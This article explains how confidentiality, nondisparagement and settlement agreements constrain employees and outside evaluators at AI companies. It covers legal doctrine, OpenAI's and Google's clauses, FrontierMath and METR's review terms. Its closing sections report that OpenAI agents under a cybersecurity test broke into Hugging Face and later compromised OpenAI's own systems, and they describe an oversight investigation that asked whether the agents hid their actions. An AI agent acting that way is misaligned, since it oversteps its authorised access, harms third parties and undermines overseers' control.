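# Settlements, Nondisparagement Clauses and Confidentiality Agreements in AI Safety Organizations

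## What these agreements are and when people sign them

AI companies, and the nonprofits that study AI's dangers, use private contracts to limit what other people may say. Employees sign most of these contracts, usually when they join or when they leave. Outside evaluators sign them before a company lets them test a model, and parties to a dispute sign them to settle it. The contracts come from ordinary employment and commercial law, and most industries use them. They drew wide attention in AI in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

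### The contracts, and how they differ from defamation law

A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal specified nonpublic information, whether that information is favorable or damaging to the company. The information does not have to be a trade secret, which the law protects because its secrecy has economic value. For example, a list of employees' salaries is not a trade secret, but an employer can still name it in an NDA, according to the legal reference site Nolo. Almost every NDA also contains exclusions, which are kinds of information the signer has no duty to protect, according to FindLaw, another legal reference site.

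A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticize someone. It can cover opinions, true statements and facts that anyone could look up. Journalists often use "NDA" for both nondisparagement and confidentiality agreements, which causes confusion. For instance, the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) is mostly about a nondisparagement agreement.

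Both promises go well beyond defamation law, which applies to everyone without a contract. Defamation is a legal claim over an injury to reputation. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* calls falsity the crux of the claim, because in the United States a true statement that harms someone's reputation does not create liability for defamation. Disparagement, by contrast, can be true or a matter of opinion, and Berger and Sawyer (2026) note in *Defamation vs. Disparagement Explained* that a person typically cannot sue over it unless the parties have agreed by contract to avoid it. The law firm Mintz warns in *Practical policies disparage me not* (2025) that people often conflate the two.

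Courts have read non-disparagement clauses literally. In an American case over a clause used by the company FreeLife, the defendant argued that "disparage" was too vague to enforce. Jaburg Wilk's *What is a non disparagement clause* recounts that the court rejected this argument after finding a definition in the *Oxford English Dictionary* that includes lowering someone "in credit or esteem". An Australian judge was equally literal in a case involving the journalist Peter van Onselen. Defamation law has a defense of "fair comment", which protects honest opinion, but the clause made no exception for it. According to Clayton Utz's *"You can't say that!" Testing the boundaries of non-disparagement clauses*, the judge held that the defense was not available against a claim for breach of contract.

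A general release is an agreement in which a person gives up legal claims against another. Someone who has signed only a release can no longer sue over the matters it covers, but can still talk about them. A separation agreement is a contract that an employer offers to a departing employee. The employee usually gives a general release and makes other promises in return for severance pay, which is money on top of the wages and leave the employer already owes. A settlement is a contract that ends a legal claim or dispute, usually for money and without a judgment. The terms overlap somewhat in practice, since a release in a separation agreement "settles" claims that the employee may never have thought of bringing.

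All of these contracts depend on consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, defines it in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* as "something of value to which a person is not already entitled". Several weeks' extra salary counts, but payment for vacation the employee has already earned does not.

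### One researcher, from hiring to settlement

Ruth, an invented safety researcher, accepts a job at a private company that builds large AI models. Her offer letter comes with an NDA, which she must sign in exchange for the job. Employers commonly require this, and the duty of secrecy commonly outlasts the job, according to IRMI's *nondisclosure agreement*, an entry in an insurance reference work.

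Some employers also ask for a nondisparagement clause at this stage. Many employees at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed one as a condition of employment, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Ruth's company does not ask for one yet.

Her offer also includes equity and an arbitration clause. The equity is 4,000 units that vest, or become hers, at 1,000 a year. If she leaves after three years, she keeps 3,000 and forfeits the rest. Because the company is private, she may have no way to sell even the vested units until it arranges a sale, which gives it some practical hold over her wealth after she leaves. Under the arbitration clause, she and the company agree in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Unlike court files, arbitration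 files are generally closed to the public. Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* describes these clauses as a way to keep disputes "out of view", and discusses bills in Congress that would keep whistleblowers' retaliation claims out of forced arbitration.

Ruth signs few new agreements while she works at the company. The company now enforces the NDA mainly through discipline, since it can dismiss her for mishandling information without suing. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has punished an employee for leaking or for criticizing it. Three employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026 said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

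Ruth leaves on bad terms after three years. The company offers her a separation agreement: twelve weeks' pay in return for a general release, a new confidentiality promise and, for the first time, a nondisparagement clause. The pay is good consideration because the company did not owe it to her. Her 3,000 vested units look more like earned vacation. Under the EEOC's reasoning, they could not be consideration for her release unless the documents granting them gave the company some power to take them back.

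A US federal statute gives employees aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, and seven more days to revoke their signature. Ruth is 31, so the statute doesn't give her this time. If she later challenged a release of her other discrimination claims, most courts would decide whether she had agreed freely by looking at the circumstances as a whole, including the clarity of the document, her education, the time she had and whether she had seen a lawyer. These factors would mostly count against a well-educated researcher who had a clear text and a few weeks to read it. Needing the money would probably not help her either. The EEOC describes a case in which an employee, who was her grandchildren's guardian and her family's source of income, signed a release for ten weeks' pay and later argued that she had had no real choice. The court held that her financial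 problems did not amount to duress.

Suppose that Ruth declines to sign. She believes that the company pushed her out because she had reported her manager for breaking the law, and she wants to bring a claim. She has given up the twelve weeks' pay but kept the right to sue, or at least to go to arbitration, so the company now has a reason to pay her to give up that right. After some months the two sides settle. The company pays her more than the twelve weeks' pay and admits nothing. Ruth drops the claim, signs a release, and promises to keep the terms confidential and not to disparage the company, which are much the same promises she refused to make when she left.

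### Three things she might want to say

Ruth now wants to say three things in public, all of which she honestly believes and all of which, let us assume, are true:

(a) an unreleased model failed one of the company's internal safety tests;

(b) the company's published safety policy is weak;

(c) her manager broke the law.

The table shows how far each promise extends on its wording, before any law that might override it.

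| Sentence | Confidentiality agreement | Nondisparagement clause | General release | Defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model failed a test | Covers it | Covers it | Does not forbid it | Applies only if it is false |
| (b) The policy is weak | Does not cover it | Covers it | Does not forbid it | Does not apply to pure opinion |
| (c) The manager broke the law | Covers it if the facts are nonpublic | Covers it if the clause protects managers | Does not forbid it, but ends her own claim | Applies only if it is false |

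The NDA covers sentence (a) because the test result is nonpublic, and it would apply even if the model had passed. The nondisparagement clause also covers the sentence, because it makes the company look bad. If the company later published the result, the NDA would ordinarily cease to matter, but the nondisparagement clause would still apply, and Ruth could breach it by drawing attention to what the company had published.

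Only the nondisparagement clause bars Ruth from publishing sentence (b). Anyone can read the policy, so she reveals nothing by judging it, and her judgment is an opinion, which is not defamation. A stranger could publish the same sentence without any legal risk, and Ruth's contracts allowed her to publish it before she signed the settlement. People who object to nondisparagement clauses in AI usually have this kind of speech in mind, because informed criticism of public safety commitments is useful to others and gives away no secrets.

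Whether Ruth can safely say sentence (c) depends on whom she tells. On paper both promises may forbid it, but reports of lawbreaking to the right authority are often protected disclosures, which means the law shields them from retaliation and a private contract cannot validly forbid them. If the manager's offense was discrimination, for example, Ruth could take it to the EEOC whatever she had signed, although her release might still prevent her from winning damages for herself. She would have much less protection if she said the same thing to a newspaper. The general release takes away her claim against the company over what the manager did, but the release itself doesn't stop her from describing it.

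Companies can narrow these promises with carve-outs, which are exceptions written into the clause. A carve-out for "safety concerns" might permit sentence (b) and, depending on how the carve-out is worded, sentence (a).

### Mutual and one-sided clauses

Ruth's nondisparagement clause is one-sided because it bars her from criticizing the company but doesn't bar the company from criticizing her. In a mutual clause, each side promises not to disparage the other. There are reasons to doubt that this is an even trade.

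An employer can hardly control what all its staff say, so it has reason to limit its own promise not to disparage a departing employee. The National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* advises employers to bargain for language that covers only certain individuals or members of management. A clause limited to the chief executive and the head of research, for example, doesn't protect a former employee whose old teammates disparage her at a conference.

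Enforcement is also harder for the individual. Shen (2024) points out in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that the witnesses to a company's disparagement are usually current employees, who may have signed confidentiality provisions themselves and do not want the evidence traced back to them. A former employee may lose a job opportunity because of a bad reference and never learn why. Shen is a lawyer arguing against the clauses and cites no figures, but the asymmetry seems real. Ruth's criticism would be public and easy to prove, whereas the company's would more likely be made in a private call. A mutual clause still has some value to someone who fears a public attack on her reputation, which is one reason employees sometimes ask for one.

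### Invalid clauses and unenforced ones

An invalid clause is one that a court would refuse to apply. A term that barred Ruth from filing a charge with the EEOC would be invalid even if she had clearly agreed to it. An unenforced clause may be valid, but the company has not sued anyone under it or has said that it will not.

The clause at Google DeepMind applies even after employees leave. The A.V. Club, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that it may not be enforceable and that Google says it does not plan to enforce it against former employees. Google has begun to remove the clause from new contracts but has not updated the old ones, so colleagues in the same job may face different restrictions on what they can say. A company spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, but some staff were unpersuaded. Dozens took part in an internal discussion group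 about the clause, according to Wilkins, and one employee said that if the company could not enforce it, the purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

The distinction matters because a company that has chosen not to enforce a clause could later decide to enforce it. New managers or a new owner might take a different view, and the existing managers might change their minds if faced with more damaging criticism. Unlike a statement of present intentions, a formal release from the promise removes that risk. Bullock and Arnold similarly note that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its most controversial terms did not change the law, so any other AI company could propose similar ones.

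Invalidity is a firmer protection in principle, but someone usually has to go to court to establish it. According to the EEOC, most employees who sign releases in severance agreements never try to challenge them. Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage a whistleblower even if the company would probably lose. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Someone in Ruth's position cannot be sure what a court would decide and would have to pay to find out, so a clause of doubtful validity may deter her nearly as much as a valid one.

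### Why the matter is sharper in AI

A few companies hold much of the evidence about the risks of advanced AI, and much of what worries their employees breaks no law. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), a group of current and former employees of AI companies, wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal acts, while many of the risks were "not yet regulated". That phrase is now partly out of date, because California and the European Union have rules that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents and that protect some whistleblowers (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). But a failed test or a weak policy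 need not break any law, and Ruth accuses nobody of a crime in her first two sentences.

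## Confidentiality agreements with employees

An employee's confidentiality agreement usually defines confidential information as almost anything nonpublic that the employee learns through the job. It often lists examples, such as source code, research results, product plans, finances and what people say in internal meetings. It typically excludes information that is already public, that the employee knew before joining, or that an outsider lawfully shared. The employee promises to keep the rest secret, to use it only for the job, and to return documents and devices on leaving. If the employee breaks these promises, the company can ask a court for damages or for an injunction, which is usually an order to stop.

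### Trade secrets and the wider class

Trade secrets are a small part of what an employee confidentiality agreement covers. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily discover it.

Courts make companies prove that their information is secret and valuable. A federal appeals court recently upheld the dismissal of claims over customer lists, pricing and internal business data, and JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* concludes from the ruling that a company cannot simply assume either. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) describes a software company that claimed 14 trade secrets and lost on all of them because it had described them too generally. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets*, a review of 2025,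 calls judges' skepticism of broad claims a clear theme of the year.

A contract claim is easier to prove than a trade secret claim. The company must show that the promise covered the information and that the employee revealed it, but not that the information was worth anything to a competitor. This may be why companies often bring both claims. More than 80% of the federal trade secret cases filed in 2023 and 2024 also included contract claims, according to the consultancy CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025). The agreement also supports the trade secret claim, since making staff sign one is an ordinary way of keeping information secret. So even a company that cares only about its trade secrets has a reason to make everyone sign, and a broad definition of confidential information means it doesn't have to list those secrets in advance.

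In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter named in the title, defines three terms for arguments about AI risk. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. Intellectual property and trade secrets are information about how a company's internal AI and software systems work that another organization could use to replicate them and erode the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is any nonpublic information about the company, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. The legal definition of a trade secret is broader than Saunders's and can also cover a customer list or a launch plan.

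### The case for secrecy, item by item

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. The company cannot recall leaked copies. A leak can therefore undo both the company's safety measures and its investment, and it is hard to think of a warning to the public that would require leaking weights.

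Training methods are the choices of data, design and procedure that let one company get more out of the same computing power than another. An engineer who leaves can remember many of them. Rivals who learn them catch up faster, which hurts the company. Some people who worry about AI risk would add that this leaves the leading developer less time to be careful. This argument for confidentiality does not extend to methods that make models safer, since the public benefits if rivals copy those.

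An employee who publishes an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers exploit it. This risk is a much stronger reason to keep the flaw's details confidential than to stop an employee from saying that the company's security is poor. There is also much less reason for secrecy once the company has fixed the flaw.

Testers looking for biological or cyber dangers try to get a model's help with tasks such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Sometimes they succeed, and the record of how they did it is itself hazardous. Even a company with no rivals would have this reason to keep the record confidential. But the conclusion that the model gave real help is far less dangerous than the transcript, and governments and the public have a much stronger claim to know that conclusion than to see the transcript.

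User data and personnel files belong in a different category because they describe people who are neither the company nor its critics. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Personnel files contain records of medical leave, performance reviews and complaints, some of them unfounded. An employee who has reported harassment may want the file kept private at least as much as the company does. People who campaign for openness about AI risk seldom ask companies to disclose this information.

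### Trade secret suits and the bugging charge

Companies are suing more often over this kind of information. CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counted a record 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. In California, where many AI companies are based, the number rose from 120 to 208, according to the Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026). CRA found that cases mentioning artificial intelligence rose from 20 in the first half of 2024 to 36 in the first half of 2025, and such filings kept growing quickly afterwards. These numbers are small, and some of the cases concern robots or medical software rather than large AI models. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI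 technology.

The clearest case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material, including details of Google's AI chips and the infrastructure it uses to train models, according to the business group EACCNY. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld the convictions for trade secret theft. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

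Suits between companies have been less conclusive. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information with them. A judge dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June. In the second ruling, the judge found that xAI had shown at most that OpenAI passively received information, which does not violate the federal statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). xAI has given notice that it will appeal.

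In July 2026 Apple made similar accusations against OpenAI and two former Apple employees, who deny them. OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple had obtained OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there, and that Apple's employment practices were designed to "trap" staff, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple denies using the rehired employee in this way or trying to suppress competition. OpenAI was thus defending its own secrets while accusing another employer of using secrecy to frighten people out of changing jobs. These positions are consistent, because a company can have real secrets and also use them as a pretext.

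In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the company has since fired, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The complaint, summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that Alfozan hid an encrypted audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans, and OpenAI's dealings with governments and business partners.

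Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not said by mid-October what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. The judge who granted bail in November said that there was "no spy story" for the moment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for assuming their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

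These cases are decent evidence that AI companies hold information worth stealing, but much weaker evidence that confidentiality agreements need to be as broad as they usually are. The companies alleged trade secret theft, so an agreement limited to trade secrets would have covered the information at issue. The bugging charge does not depend on a contract. None of these cases is about an employee who warned the public of a danger.

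### Failed tests, skipped evaluations and broken policies

Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher, also knows that the company skipped an evaluation it normally runs and that a launch departed from the published safety policy. Neither fact is public, and her NDA covers both, along with the failed safety test. Yet she could tell the public each of the three in a sentence that would give a competitor almost nothing to copy.

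The company has the strongest case for secrecy about the failed test. US law can treat knowledge of what does not work as a trade secret, because it spares a rival the cost of finding out. A detailed report on why a training method produced a model that deceives its users might well qualify. The bare statement that the model failed would save a rival very little, although it might reveal that the model exists. The skipped evaluation produced no technical information. The company has already made its policy public, and only insiders are in a position to know whether the company followed it.

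A company could still defend secrecy about such things on other grounds. One is that partial information can mislead. Perhaps the company skipped the evaluation because it had just run the same one on a nearly identical model, and Ruth, who works on another team, doesn't know this. Another is that managers who expect every bad result to reach a newspaper may order fewer tests, or ask staff to record the results vaguely. This second concern is serious, and it would apply even to a monopolist or a charity. But it is a better argument for delaying disclosure, or for reporting confidentially to someone independent, than for permanent silence.

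Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, but the case for confidentiality is weaker here because the remarks reveal nothing about how the technology works. Saunders would let employees use such confidential information to raise risk-related concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Revealing more would be a last resort. Once a company has an adequate anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, employees should try that first. In one of Saunders's examples, an employee reports a concern, gets no answer by the 30-day deadline, and only then talks to a reporter, sharing as little as possible.

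The weakness of this scheme is its narrow definition of a trade secret. If a tester got a model to produce instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions would not help anyone replicate the model, so they fall outside Saunders's protected class, and they clearly relate to risk. The same is true of some security flaws. Saunders does say that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that the principles need more detail before they become rules. A workable version would have to explicitly protect hazardous details and personal data as well as trade secrets.

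Existing law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law, but Ruth's three facts may not involve a violation. Her case also suggests why Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluator METR, thinks confidentiality constrains people more than nondisparagement does. If the company released Ruth from her nondisparagement clause, she could call its safety policy weak but still could not say that the company had broken it.

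### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The press reported at the time that he was fired for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

By Aschenbrenner's account, the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future. After checking it for sensitive material, he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal practice at the company. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought this was no secret, because OpenAI had publicly given his team a four-year timetable. He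 also said that OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

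Both sides' accounts are consistent with him having shared an internal document with outsiders. Whether that was a leak depends on how one reads "nonpublic". A company can reasonably want to control when its planning dates are released, but if the dates were already public, the usual exclusion for public information would cover them, even in an internal document. Outsiders cannot settle this because the document is not public. They also cannot check how freely his colleagues shared similar drafts, which matters because a broad rule that staff routinely ignore lets managers choose whom to punish. Sending the security memo to the board was not a leak under any ordinary definition, because a board is part of the company. If the memo did contribute to his firing, the reason was something other than confidentiality.

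### A nonprofit that kept its research secret

Organizations also keep research secret for noncommercial reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a specific safety benefit.

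Soares's main reason was that a better understanding of how minds and AI systems work might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Researchers often could not tell in advance which ideas would have this effect. Soares argued that if they expected to publish, they would avoid promising lines of thought until they had worked out the possible harm. Secrecy would let them think first and decide later whether to release a result, which could not be withdrawn once published.

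The policy prevented donors and other researchers from evaluating the work it kept private, and it deprived the institute of criticism that might have exposed mistakes early. The institute still published some theoretical work, but outsiders had to take most of the new program on trust.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it covered by the policy, had largely failed, meaning that Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Most ambitious research fails, so this does not show that secrecy was the cause. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the unpublished ideas were dangerous enough to justify hiding them. By January 2024 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book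 for general readers that argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

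## Confidentiality agreements with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test AI models so that governments and the public don't have to rely only on the developer's word. The most useful tests require things that only the developer can provide, such as a model before its release, a version without its usual safeguards, or internal documents. In return, the evaluator signs an NDA and often lets the company review its report before publication. An evaluator who refuses these terms can still test the released model as a customer, but by then the company has decided to release it.

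METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, keeps secret even which developer's unreleased model it is testing, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Staff refer to these models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model is meant. They also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

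METR's staff may make specific criticisms based on public facts, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But METR asks them not to make sweeping claims outside official communications, such as that no company's model is close to being able to do a certain task, because a listener might take this as a hint about unreleased models. The rule has a sensible purpose, but it stops some of the best-informed people in the field from giving their overall impression of it.

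### Redaction, delay, veto and hidden relationships

A contract may give the company any of four powers over what an evaluator publishes. A power to redact lets the company remove particular details, such as a training method or instructions for an attack. Readers lose little from this if the evaluator can tell them where the cuts are and whether they matter. A power to delay lets the company hold back a report, perhaps until it has fixed a security flaw. A few weeks' delay is easy to justify for that purpose, but a warning published after a model's launch comes too late to affect the launch.

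A veto lets the company stop publication altogether. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under NDAs that gave it no right to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, so the companies in effect had a veto. A company may also be able to hide the relationship by barring the evaluator from revealing who funds the work or provides access. Readers who don't know about the relationship have no reason to ask whether the company could redact, delay or veto the report.

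A right to redact "nonpublic information" can work as a veto unless the contract protects the evaluator's conclusion. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is nonpublic, including a finding that a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced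 its o3 model in December.

OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote o3, which scored 25.2% when the previous best was 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. At that point, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. It disclosed this in early 2025, after one of its contractors complained on the online forum LessWrong.

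More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. According to the LessWrong post, which The Decoder summarizes, they had signed NDAs covering the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. They were therefore keeping the problems secret from AI companies without knowing that one of those companies already had them. The contract only partly explains why they did not know. Epoch says the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it failed to do so systematically.

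Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but a company that has the solutions can gain an advantage without training on them, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

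The natural safeguard is a holdout set of problems whose solutions the company cannot see. Besiroglu mentioned one in the apology, but Epoch later explained that it was still finalizing the set, which would contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set to check o3's score with when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI had no veto over results, and Epoch was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. The harm came from not disclosing the relationship, because readers saw the score without a fact they needed to interpret it. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for someone to ask. It said this would apply to a harder set of problems that OpenAI had also commissioned. Ownership of the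 original problems did not change, and Epoch still could not share them without OpenAI's written permission.

### What METR can publish about the companies it reviews

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Its published terms vary by project.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under an NDA and with constraints from legal review, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato of METR later listed some of what was cut, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. Outsiders have to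 trust Sato that the cuts did not affect the conclusions or tone, but listing them is much better than leaving them unexplained.

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR commented publicly on the redactions. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This is a good way to handle real secrets, because someone outside the company reads the redacted passages and can object if the redactions seem to hide bad news.

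Outside review of redactions works less well when the company leaves sensitive evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the company's internal tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

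METR was still able to publish an unfavorable judgment. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the section of Anthropic's report on AI automating research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterward. METR's list of publications includes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 and two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, the latest from November. This is one company's response to one criticism, but it is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company publicly and keep its access.

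METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in which it gave the companies private reports and published a single public report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it. Companies may share more under this arrangement, but the public then depends on METR being free to include the important findings from the private reports in the public one.

### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

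In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then allowed two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

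OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. These included what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Limits like these can keep embarrassing facts out of a report without redaction, because the evaluator is not allowed to look for them.

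Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It first offered two days, then invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They spent six days there in total. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too.

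OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the arrangement, while OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

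OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credit. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows that an evaluator's dependence on future access can influence a report even when the company demands no particular change.

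On LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that no other industry would call such a report independent. The reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI's terms. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

The report is good evidence about what the agents did during one week in July. It was not meant to show that OpenAI as a whole can be trusted, and the first reader is right that OpenAI had too much control for it to do so. For the events before and after that week, readers depend mainly on OpenAI's 37-page account, described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see that account before publication and did not check its claims.

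### Government testing institutes

The public knows less about the terms on which government institutes test models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The announcement did not mention any right to publish findings over a company's objection. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude and published joint reports on them.

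Companies took part in these tests voluntarily, so the institutes had some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with them. But a government institute can pass a worrying result to ministers or security officials, who may be able to act on it in secret. Secrecy is therefore less harmful when a government does the testing, although it leaves the public with little basis for judging a model.

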